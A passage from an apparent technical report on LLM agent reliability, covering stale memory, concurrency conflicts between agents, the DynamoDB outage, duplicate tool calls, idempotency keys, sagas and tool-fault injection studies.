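|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem (memory add-on) | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem (the researchers' own prototype) | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

An agent can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to act on the update. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models, recognised four changes in five when asked directly but corrected only about one false assumption in five. LightMem retrieved the new statement for 67.8% of ordinary requests, but still answered 78.6% of those wrongly. It stored the old and new statements side by side and rarely marked the old one as needing an update. CUPMem decides which old memories to retire when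 new information arrives. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini, the small model behind it, from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the system still acted on the change in little more than a third of ordinary requests.

Sun and He (2026) explain in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* that outdated facts are hard to catch in answers to ordinary requests because an answer can depend on an old fact without mentioning it. For example, an order for 600 units based on an old stock figure of 400 does not mention the 400, so a reviewer who checks the order's claims one by one has no stock figure to check. Sun and He asked GPT-5.5 to list the outdated assumptions behind draft answers to the STALE questions. It found the outdated fact in 88% of the answers to direct questions but in only 38% of the answers to ordinary requests.

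StateAuditor, a proposed remedy, starts from the facts that have changed and checks whether the draft answer fits the new values. On the full set of conflicts it scored 73.6%, against 68.6% for an earlier version of the same tool. It also rewrote 80% of answers in cases where no fact had changed, mostly by adding a question for the user to confirm. A variant that only made repairs cut this rewriting to 3% and still scored 72.3%. On HorizonBench, a separate test of changing preferences, StateAuditor raised accuracy from 30.8% to 45.8%, although a control version that did not track the changes reached 41.7%. On a harder set of 120 cases, StateAuditor produced no significant gain.

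The way a memory is presented also affects how far a model trusts it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 scenarios with three possible actions each. In half of the scenarios, a stored note was the model's only information about a relevant fact, such as the user's usual airline. When the note was outdated, the models followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. They had nothing to check it against, so a lone stale report will almost always determine the model's choice.

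In the other half, the prompt also contained the correct current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar that shows the meeting in Room B. The three larger models ignored an ordinary outdated note, and the smallest followed it in 19% of cases. The result reversed when Hu and Ramachandran made the outdated note look newer than the calendar entry. In the strongest version of this test, the smallest model followed the note in 63% of cases and the largest in every case. The larger models also read the dates more accurately, which may be why a wrong date misled them more, but Hu and Ramachandran could not rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

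Messages between agents can easily carry a misleading date of this sort. If the stock agent reads the database at nine and sends its report at half past ten, the message carries the later time, although the figure in it predates the wholesale order. A report should therefore state both when the agent read the source and when it sent the message.

Hu and Ramachandran also compared ways of presenting the conflict. With both values unlabeled in the prompt, the four models chose correctly in 37% to 49% of cases. With the source and time attached to each value, the two larger models reached 90% and 95%, but the smaller two reached only 79% and 72%. Removing the outdated value beforehand brought all four to at least 95%. The models are small, and the "calendar" was fixed text in the prompt, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. The ranking of the remedies matches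 the Concord results, where removing the old text also worked best.

### When re-reading pays

Reading the source again costs time and money, and acting on stale data costs more, but only if the data is in fact stale. A simple rule weighs one against the other. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the literature, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Changes to the source arrive at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate λ.
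- Any change makes the data wrong, and acting on wrong data costs a fixed amount L.
- Reading the source costs c, always returns the correct value, and does no other harm.
- The value stays correct between the new reading and the action.

Under the first assumption, the probability that no change has occurred in a period of length a is e^(−λa). Data of age a is therefore stale with probability 1 − e^(−λa), and the expected loss from acting on it is L × (1 − e^(−λa)). Re-reading pays when this exceeds the cost of reading:

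L × (1 − e^(−λa)) > c

Dividing by L and rearranging gives e^(−λa) < 1 − c/L. Taking logarithms gives the threshold:

a > −ln(1 − c/L) / λ

Suppose a relevant change happens once every two hours on average (λ = 0.5 an hour), a new reading costs $1 (c), and acting on stale data costs $50 (L). The break-even age is then −ln(1 − c/L)/λ = −ln(0.98)/0.5 ≈ 0.04 hours, or about 2.4 minutes. The purchasing agent's stock figure is two hours old, so it has a 63% chance of being stale. The expected loss from acting on it is about $32, far more than the $1 for a new reading.

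At the threshold age, the data has only a 2% chance of being stale, so 49 out of 50 readings would find nothing new. Reading again is still worthwhile because one avoided loss covers the cost of fifty readings. When the cost of a reading, c, is small compared with the loss, L, the threshold is close to c/(λL), so doubling either the rate of change λ or the loss roughly halves the age at which to read again. If c is equal to or greater than L, reading again is never worthwhile.

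The assumptions are rough because sales cluster at certain hours, and selling one unit does far less harm than selling 250. A shop could estimate λ from its sales records by counting only the changes large enough to alter the order.

Reading may not be harmless either. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They gave the agent either a current observation or one from two actions earlier, then continued the run from the same point both with and without a fresh look at the surroundings. Among 93 tasks that the agent normally completed, an immediate fresh look raised success by 7.5 percentage points when the observation was stale, although the uncertainty range included zero. When the observation was current, the fresh look lowered success by 6.5 points.

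To include this in the rule, let h be the expected cost of disturbing an agent whose data was still right. Re-reading is worthwhile when the probability that the data is stale exceeds (c + h)/(L + h). If re-reading causes the agent to fail 6.45% of such tasks, at $50 each, h is about $3.20, and the threshold in the example rises from 2.4 minutes to about 10. The 6.45% figure comes from household tasks and may not carry over to a stock query, but an agent that constantly re-reads everything could fail more tasks as well as spend more on fees.

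Part of the benefit came from something other than the new information. In another test on stale observations, Xiao and colleagues had the agent take the fresh look but hid the result, and this still rescued eight of the ten tasks that a full fresh look rescued. The extra step may have broken an unproductive pattern, though the experiment does not settle this. They then trained a small program to predict whether a fresh look would help. It intervened in 16.3% of runs, never when the observation was correct, and raised overall success from 70.3% to 73.3%. It did better than a simpler detector of unusual behaviour, but the difference could have been due to chance.

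On their own, models judge the age of data poorly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) compares 18 models with people on whether an assistant should call a tool again or answer from an earlier result, after gaps of different lengths and in scenarios from archives to stock markets. On a measure of agreement with the human choices, where guessing scores 50%, no model got much above 55% without timestamps or exceeded 65% with them. A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. The models called tools more often as the conversation grew longer, which suggests that they used its length as a stand-in for elapsed time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A rule like the one above needs only a clock and three numbers, so ordinary software can apply it before the agent acts.

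### Expiry times, version numbers and change notifications

Software has three common ways to tell that a copy of some data may be out of date. It can set an expiry time and discard the copy when it reaches that age. It can compare the copy's version number with the source's, which changes whenever the source does. It can also receive a change notification from the source, or from a program watching it, when the data changes.

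| Mechanism | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Any change, once the copy reaches its age limit, even if the source gives no signal | Changes before the limit; it also discards copies that are still right |
| Version number | Every recorded change since the reading, at the moment of the check | Changes between the check and the action; facts that lapse with the date |
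| Change notification | Changes soon after they happen, without repeated checks | Changes by a route nobody watches; lost notices; facts that lapse with the date |

An expiry time needs no support from the source, so it is the only option for a website or supplier's system that offers neither versions nor change notices. It also suits a quote that runs out on Friday, provided the limit is set to the date in the quote. Its weakness is that it depends on elapsed time, not on whether the data has changed. With a five-minute limit, the purchasing agent can use a figure that became wrong four minutes ago, and it has to fetch an unchanged figure twelve times an hour.

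With version numbers, an agent can check whether data has changed instead of guessing, and comparing two numbers is usually less work than rereading a long document. The source must keep version numbers, though, and the agent or its software must check them. The stock may also change between the check and the order. The same gap allows two agents to overwrite each other's work in shared files. A hash can serve as a version number too, but unlike a numbered version, it returns to its old value if a file changes and then changes back. This does no harm to a purchasing agent that needs only the current stock.

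Notifications are the fastest of the three, but a system can lose or delay them like any other message. They also help only if the recipient acts on them. In the Concord experiment, the alerts arrived, but up to 42.5% of tasks remained unrecovered because many agents carried on without rereading the file.

Computer processors have long combined versions of these ideas. Each processor core keeps its own copies of data from main memory, and when one core changes a value, the others receive a signal that their copies are invalid. They fetch the new value only when they next need it. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies this method to documents that several agents share, and gives each document a version number. It also limits how many steps an agent may keep working with an outdated copy. In simulations, this used 84% to 95% fewer tokens than sending the full document to every agent after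 each change. The savings were smallest when the document changed most often. The simulations did not test whether real agents gave better answers.

The shop could also combine the three methods. When the stock changes, the warehouse database notifies the software that runs the purchasing agent, and the software replaces the old figure in the context. The figure also expires after a few minutes, in case a notice gets lost. Just before the order goes out, the software compares versions. For that check, the stock agent's report has to include the table version along with the quantity, for example "400 units, warehouse table version 8812, read at 9:00". If the table has reached version 8813 by eleven o'clock, the software holds the order and fetches the stock figure again, and the purchasing agent orders 850 units.

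## Several agents changing the same data

So far, only sales have changed the stock without the knowledge of the shop's purchasing agent. Other agents can change the data too, including a second purchasing agent with the same job. Suppose the orchestrator's daily run starts agent A while a low-stock alert starts agent B. The forecast is still 1,000 units. Besides the stock count, the database records units on order, currently 0.

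1. A reads 400 units on hand and 0 on order.
2. B reads the same two figures.
3. A orders 600 units from the supplier and sets the field to 0 + 600 = 600.
4. B orders 600 units and also sets the field to 0 + 600 = 600.

The supplier will deliver 1,200 units, but the database shows 600 on order because B's write erased A's. Database engineers call this a lost update. The next agent to check adds 400 and 600, gets exactly the forecast, and has no reason to cancel the excess.

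The database could do the addition itself, so that each agent sends "add 600" instead of a finished total. The field would then correctly show 1,200, but the shop would still have ordered 600 units too many. What remains is a check that is out of date by the time the action follows. Each agent saw that nothing was on order, and that was true when it looked. Looking again just before ordering narrows the gap without closing it, because both agents can take the second look before either one orders. To close it, the database has to check the field and reserve the order in one indivisible step. (A single agent can also order twice by repeating a call that seemed to fail, which is a separate problem.)

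Two changes can also be valid separately and wrong together. Suppose the warehouse has room for 1,000 more units, and one agent orders 600 kettles while another orders 600 toasters. Each order fits on its own, but together they exceed the space by 200 units. The agents write to different records, so no update is lost, and version checks on those records won't detect the problem because the limit applies to the total.

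In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of conflict in a simulated world. Four users asked, in every possible order, for an object with room for one to four of them. An older version of the simulation overbooked the object in all 72 cases where there were more users than places. Checking each request against the state left by the previous one prevented this. Refusing every competing request also prevented it, but then nobody got a place. In another task, six agents had to pass through a doorway. Only 31.25% reached their goal in time when the software refused competing requests, compared with 90.28% when it drew lots. The agents followed scripts, so the tests compared ways of settling conflicts and did not measure how language models behave.

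### Locks, version checks and separate copies

Databases usually aim for serializability, which means that running several jobs at once must give the same result as running them one after another in some order. With the two purchasing agents, either order gives the right total, because whichever goes first buys 600 units and the other sees that they are on the way and buys nothing. Engineers have three common ways to get this result or something close to it.

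Locks let an agent reserve the data it uses. In the standard scheme, two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on whatever it reads, so that others can read it but not change it, and an exclusive lock on whatever it changes. It holds the locks until it has finished. If A and B have both read the on-order field, neither can change it until the other releases its shared lock. This is a deadlock, and the software has to cancel one agent and restart it.

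Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without waiting. Each agent keeps its changes private and remembers which versions of the data it read. When the agent finishes, the software compares those versions with the current ones. If they match, it applies the changes. Otherwise it discards them and makes the agent redo the job. A would pass this check, while B would fail it, start over and find 600 units on order.

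The third way is to give each agent its own copy of the data and merge the copies when the agents finish. Programmers have long worked like this with the version-control system Git, and it is a natural choice for parallel coding agents.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why all three work poorly for agents. Database jobs typically last milliseconds, so waiting for a lock or redoing a job takes little time, but an agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model generates text. Agents also read far more than they use, for example by searching a whole code project, so they lock data that others need and fail version checks because of changes that don't affect their work. Nobody can narrow down what an agent will read in advance, because it works out what it needs as it goes.

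Redoing the work can be expensive. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let groups of coding agents keep improving a program for up to 20 hours, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average. They weren't studying conflicts, but a group that failed a version check at the end of such a run would have to pay for most of the work again.

Some changes can't be held until a final check. An order reaches the supplier as soon as the agent places it, and a command to a running server takes effect immediately. A company also can't give each agent a copy of its live systems and merge the copies afterwards.

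### When coding agents merge their work

Merging works better for code, where there is also the most evidence. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes, that coding agents had submitted to 2,807 projects. In 79.4% of cases, another agent-written pull request was open in the same project at the same time. The researchers took one such pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge each pair. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of the pairs in which both changes came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of the pairs from different products. The two groups come from different projects, so the gap may be due more to the projects than to mixing agents. In about 42% of the conflicting files, either one agent had deleted a file that the other was editing, or both had created a file with the same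 name.

Git reports a conflict when two changes edit the same lines, but it compares only text, so it can merge changes that don't work together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example from a program that looks up prices. One agent adds a cache, a stored copy of each price, and makes the existing update function clear it. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Both changes work alone, and they merge without a conflict. But when a bulk update changes a cached price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100 because the bulk update doesn't clear the cache.

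Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks in which one change altered a function that an agent's new code relied on. GPT-5.5 produced code that failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. When it received a short, accurate message describing the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs recovered. The researchers also tested agents on 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework, and found only one such failure in 834 runs. Developers had already reviewed and accepted those changes, and may have made them compatible. The study therefore couldn't measure how often such failures happen in everyday work.

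Messages help less when agents have to write them while they work. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests for the same project. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants the option of descending order, and both requests require changing the same line of code. In tasks where the changes collided like this, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests satisfied them 62% of the time, while two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, did so 16% of the time. In tasks where the two pieces of code had to fit together, the rates were 86% and 57%. Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages closed only a small part of the gap. The agents mostly wrote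 about the right things, but some read their messages too late, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

### CoAgent

CoAgent has software send a message when an agent actually changes something that another has read. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues designed it for live systems, where agents cannot work on separate copies. They start from a conflict they measured on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that keeps programs running on them. A bad update had left three services running a faulty version, and a repair agent had to find and fix them. Meanwhile, a release agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later receives a small share of users, for one of the three, called geo.

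1. The repair agent lists the cluster and finds the three faulty services.
2. The release agent reads which version geo is running and gets the faulty one.
3. The release agent creates the canary with that version.
4. The repair agent fixes the three services on its list, which doesn't include the canary.

Both agents reported success. The repair agent's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident. The canary was not yet running, so it would not trigger an alarm until the next release sent users to it. The canary would have had the correct version if either agent had finished before the other began. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because they never wrote to the same object.

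CoAgent sits between the agents and their tools, and handles such a case as follows:

- Before the agents start, it ranks them. The result should match a run in which they worked one after another in that order.
- Every tool declares what it reads and what it changes. Before making a change, the tool saves whatever it would need to undo it.
- All agents work at once, and their changes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent puts the new value into the later agent's context before its next step. The model then judges whether its plan depended on the old value, and redoes only the affected actions.
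- If changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent corrects the order itself, where necessary by undoing and reapplying them.

Notices go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones. Without this rule, two agents could invalidate each other's work forever. For example, if one must set x to half of y and the other must set y to half of x, each change gives the other a reason to start again.

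In the shop, A's order would trigger a notice to B that 600 units were on order. If B had already placed its own order, it could cancel if the supplier allowed it. For irreversible actions, such as payments, CoAgent makes an agent wait until every agent ranked before it has finished.

For the main experiment, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues took five tasks from a simulated office and five from a live cluster, and wrote a second task to clash with each. Two agents, using the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted each pair ten times under every method. A trial counted as correct if the outcome matched that of the agents working one after the other, in either order. In the table, the canary column covers one of the ten pairs, and the other columns give averages relative to the agents working one after the other.

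| Method | Canary pair | Speed | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | 50.2 s, correct | 1× | 1× |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | about 1.5× | about 1× |
| Locks | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04× | substantially higher |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Without coordination, 13% of trials were correct. CoAgent came within about 5% of having the agents work in turn. Locks and optimistic control also made far more trials correct, but they used up the time parallel work was supposed to save. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic control discarded an agent's work an average of 0.95 times per trial. In the canary pair, optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of the release agent's work because the repair had changed services the release agent had listed at the start. With CoAgent, the release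 agent changed the canary's version in a single step, 6.4 seconds after the repair agent had fixed geo.

The researchers chose these pairs because they would collide, so the results are weak evidence about workloads in which agents seldom touch the same data. Optimistic control should do much better there, since it would rarely have to redo work. The canary pair also took under a minute when run in turn, and the method has not been shown to work on runs that last hours. Its proof of serializability assumes that the model judges every notice correctly, but in five of the 100 trials the agent misjudged a notice's relevance, for example by dismissing one that mattered. CoAgent also relies on agents using its own tools, so it would send no notice if a person edited the cluster directly.

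### An old plan over a newer one

The best-documented recent case of a stale check involved ordinary automation, not AI agents. In October 2025, a fault in automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its database service DynamoDB unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the programs that maintain DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses.

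One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to publish. Three copies of another, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the work would continue if one failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor fell far behind after making this check. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. At that moment the slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan for the main DynamoDB address with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the service's name led to no address.

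The deletion also left the system in a state that the Enactors couldn't handle, so further updates failed and engineers had to repair it by hand. DynamoDB was unreachable for many customers from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until about 2:40 a.m., and problems in other AWS services continued until the following afternoon.

The Enactors did use locks, so only one at a time could change a given address entry. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, describes the locks in a talk (automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*). One Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, and newer plans appeared while it waited between attempts. The lock prevented simultaneous writes, but the Enactor had checked its plan's age long before it finally got the lock. Comparing the plans again while holding the lock, in the same step as the write, would have stopped the old plan.

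The outage shows that the result of a check can go out of date in carefully built software simply because one program is slow, without any faulty reasoning. An AI agent that thinks for minutes between reading and writing routinely leaves the same gap open. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, since Howard says a test could run a million times without producing that sequence of events. The outage involved no language model, so it isn't evidence of how often AI agents overwrite each other's work, or of whether a model would have noticed that its plan was old.

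## Failed tool calls and half-finished work

A single purchasing agent can also place the same order twice. Suppose it sends a supplier an order for 600 units, and the tool times out after 30 seconds without an answer. The agent sends the order again, receives a confirmation and reports that 600 units are on the way. A week later the supplier delivers 1,200, because the first order had gone through and only its confirmation was lost.

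A timeout shows that no answer came in time, which leaves at least three possibilities:

1. The request never reached the supplier, so there is no order.
2. The supplier recorded the order, but the confirmation got lost.
3. The request is still waiting in a queue and will take effect later.

If an order request times out, resending it duplicates the order if the first request went through, while giving up leaves the shop short of stock if it didn't. The agent sees the same timeout either way, so reasoning harder about the message won't help. A server error can be just as ambiguous, since the server may have failed after it saved the order. If a batch request with ten orders times out after the fifth, resending all ten duplicates five of them.

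### Checking before trying again

The natural remedy is to check the supplier's list of orders before resending. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) puts this check into the software around the agent. After an uncertain result, the software checks whether the intended outcome already exists, and the agent repeats the action only if it doesn't.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much checking helps. He built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made calls to them fail in twelve ways. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect, so he could count duplicates even when an agent later reversed them. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

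When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they almost always checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check can resolve.

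Checking failed when the first request was still on its way. In the shop, the sequence would look like this:

1. At 10:00:00 the agent sends the order, which gets stuck in a queue.
2. At 10:00:30 the call times out.
3. At 10:00:40 the agent looks at the supplier's list and finds no order.
4. At 10:00:45 it sends the order again, and the supplier accepts it.
5. At 10:01:30 the first order leaves the queue, and the supplier accepts that too.

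The strongest models produced a duplicate in 56% of such runs. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending the request ended in a duplicate. Most of the agents had allowed time for the list to update, but they measured that time from the error, and the action took effect later.

Li proves that no method based on checking alone can both avoid duplicates and always finish the job when the first request was lost. A method that always finishes the job must resend a lost request within some time T after the timeout. Now suppose the request was only slow, and its effect becomes visible after T. Until it resends, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both cases, so it also resends the slow request and creates a duplicate.

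The proof allows one exception, when there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. In tests where slow requests always took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right, compared with 39% without the wait. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

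Agents can duplicate more actions when they check a lagging list than when they have no list at all. The strongest models usually asked a human operator when they had no way to check, and they duplicated the action in 13% of runs. When they had a list, they trusted it, and they duplicated the action in 28% of runs if it was up to date and 31% if it lagged. Li's operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 simulated minutes, which few shops could promise.

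### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a product's minimum stock to 200 is idempotent, but ordering 600 units is not. The word comes from algebra, and database researchers adopted it in the 1970s for recovery after a crash. A database recovers by replaying its log of changes. It may crash again during the replay, so replaying a change a second time must not alter the result.

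An idempotency key gives the same property to an action that lacks it. The key is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat:

1. When the purchasing agent decides to order, its software creates a key, such as "restock-7731", and stores it.
2. The first request carries the key, and the supplier saves the order and the key in one step.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and the agent resends the order with the same key.
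4. The supplier finds the key, creates no second order and returns the original confirmation.

The key also prevents a duplicate order when a request is slow and the agent sends it again. Whichever copy arrives first creates the order, and the supplier recognises the other as a repeat. Li's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so reusing a key with different details, such as a quantity changed to 650, would return an error and alert the agent to the problem.

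In Li's original set-up, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. He then added them to every action that was unsafe to repeat and reran the tests with four models. The table shows how often runs ended with a duplicate:

| What went wrong | What the agent saw | Keys on a few actions | Keys on every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Server failed after acting | Server error | 21% | 6% |
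| Request still on its way | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch carried out | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

In the last row, the agent never sees a problem, so checking can't help and only a key sent with the first request can prevent a duplicate. Overall, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs without being told to. When they repeated a slow request with the original key, none of the 432 repeats created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or made up a new one for the second, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one.

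A key therefore has to identify the decision to order, not each attempt to place the order. Duplicate orders can also occur when two purchasing agents both decide to restock the same product. If each invents its own key, the supplier accepts both orders. If the software builds the key from the product and the date, the agents send the same key and the supplier acts once. But the shop then can't place a second order for that product on the same day unless someone changes the key.

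Idempotency keys work only if the receiving service supports them, and many services don't. In Li's original set-up, two of the eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and he suspects that many real services do worse. His services were simulated, so the exact rates may not carry over. Keys work for the same reason in real services, as long as the receiver remembers every key for longer than any request can be delayed.

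### Undoing work step by step

Many jobs have several steps, and a later step can fail after earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose an agent reserves money in the shop's budget, books storage space and then tries to place the order, but the supplier refuses it. The shop now has money reserved and a paid storage booking for goods that will never come.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a remedy for databases in 1987, which they called a saga. They were concerned with jobs that run for so long that holding locks until the end would block everybody else. A saga splits such a job into short steps, each of which takes effect at once, and pairs every step with another that undoes it. If a step fails, the software undoes the completed ones in reverse order:

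| Step | Undoing step |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve $6,000 in the budget | Release the $6,000 |
| 2. Book storage space | Cancel the booking |
| 3. Order 600 units | Cancel the order |

If the supplier refuses the order, the software cancels the storage booking and then releases the money. This design suits agents because they also run too long to hold locks. But other agents can see the half-finished state. While the booking stands, an agent that needs space for other goods may rent some elsewhere at a higher price, and cancelling the first booking doesn't undo that rental.

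An undoing step is also a tool call, so it can time out like any other. Cancelling an order must therefore be safe to repeat, and safe to attempt before the supplier has received the order. If the order is stuck in a queue and the cancellation arrives first, the supplier finds nothing to cancel and then accepts the order. To prevent this, the agent can send the cancellation with the order's idempotency key, and the supplier can refuse any order whose key it has already cancelled.

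Some actions cannot be undone. An agent cannot unsend an email, take back a price list that a competitor has seen, or recover deleted data that had no backup. Others can be only partly undone. A refund returns the money, but the customer has still been charged, which is why Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. A supplier may accept a cancellation before it ships the goods but charge for a return afterwards. An agent can limit the damage by leaving the irreversible step until last, once all the other steps have succeeded.

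Agents don't seem to take extra care with irreversible actions on their own. After an uncertain result, agents in Li's tests repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The gap is small enough to be due to chance.

### How retries multiply

Retries can worsen an overload even when every call is safe to repeat. Suppose the purchasing agent calls its order tool, which calls the supplier's website, which calls the order service, which calls the database. If the database is overloaded and each of the four callers tries every call three times before giving up, one order can cause 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 database calls.

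Engineers have three common ways to limit this:

- With exponential backoff, the sender waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. It usually adds a random amount, so that a thousand senders that failed together don't all come back together. Backoff spreads the calls out, but there can still be 81 of them.
- Letting only one layer retry cuts the 81 calls to three, provided the other layers pass the failure up.
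- A retry budget caps retries as a share of ordinary traffic. If every layer may add at most 10%, four layers together raise the load by at most 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), even when everything fails.

Circuit breakers go further and stop calls to a failing service altogether for a while.

The choice of layer matters especially for agents, because a model can't assess a failure that isn't reported to it. Li tested software that repeated failed calls up to three times, with exponential backoff, before telling the model anything, as many client libraries do by default. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because when a confirmation was lost, the software repeated the completed action before the model could check. Zhou and colleagues' delivery protection avoids this by discarding repeated calls at the receiving end.

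The agent itself can also retry, and it doesn't follow a fixed rule. Iannillo and colleagues found 38 runs in which an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, with up to 12 calls in a series. The agents often changed a detail each time, as if the wording of the request had caused the failure. A retry budget should therefore count all calls to the tool, since counting only identical requests would miss these retries.

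### What broken tools do to an agent's work

Iannillo and colleagues found those loops with MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and makes calls fail. It can slightly alter a result, replace much of it with wrong content, return the wrong type of data, report an error, delay the answer by 30 seconds or never answer. A fault can be permanent, intermittent or limited to a single call.

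MCP-Injector based its mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that provide MCP tools. A language model classified the threads, and MCP-Injector drew each kind of fault in proportion to its share of the reported failures. Permanent explicit errors, such as a refusal of access on every call, made up almost two thirds of the mix.

Agents built on three frameworks and two models, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, attempted 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with it passing everything through unchanged, and with it injecting faults. A language model graded the 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

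Between 88% and 97% of runs with faults still finished, depending on the model and framework, but the agents mostly delivered worse work. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell from 8.26 to 3.53, almost as far as it did across all runs. Someone who monitored only whether the agents finished would have noticed little of this. The drop varied by task, from 97% for one that needed live data on video games to 19% for unit conversions, which the models could do from memory.

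Without faults the two models scored about the same, and the larger one tolerated faults no better. It finished 91.1% of its runs with faults and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap existed without faults too. Several things may have cancelled out any advantage of size:

- The larger model met more faults, 4.6 per run against 3.9.
- Its retry loops were slightly longer.
- It wrote longer outputs, although both models had the same limit of 16,000 tokens.
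- Most of its unfinished runs hit the time limit.

Iannillo and colleagues present these as possible explanations. A simpler limit is that about 91% of the faults were permanent, and no model can get a stock figure from a tool that fails on every call. A larger model could help an agent find another tool or report the problem clearly, but the grading gave little credit for an honest report. An agent that said it couldn't query a map service and offered another approach scored zero.

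The drop to 3.23 doesn't predict how agents fare in ordinary use. The researchers call the fault mix a stress profile, not a failure rate, because GitHub reports overrepresent lasting faults. Almost nine in ten of the runs with faults had at least one lasting fault, and once a permanent fault was drawn, it affected every later call.

The framework seemed to matter more than model size, although the evidence was weak. LangChain lost the least, and in the other two frameworks the larger model finished fewer runs. The frameworks differ both in how many calls they make and in how they pass errors to the model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

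### How an error reaches the agent

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied the second of these differences by itself. They kept the error the same and varied four things about its delivery:

- Placement. The error stayed in the tool's result, or a note repeated it in a user's message.
- Guidance. The agent received no advice, or one sentence on what to do next.
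- History. The failed call stayed in the context, or the software removed it.
- Turn. The note joined an existing message, or it opened a new one after the failure.

Researchers tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of error, each with its own correct response. The agent should repeat the same request after a temporary fault, correct the request after a wrong argument, and stop and tell the user if it is refused access.

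In the first study, when the error appeared only in the tool's result, without guidance, five of the six models retried the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. When a user's message repeated the error, the same five responded correctly almost every time to both temporary faults and wrong arguments. But when the message repeated the error without guidance, two models became worse at stopping after they were denied access.

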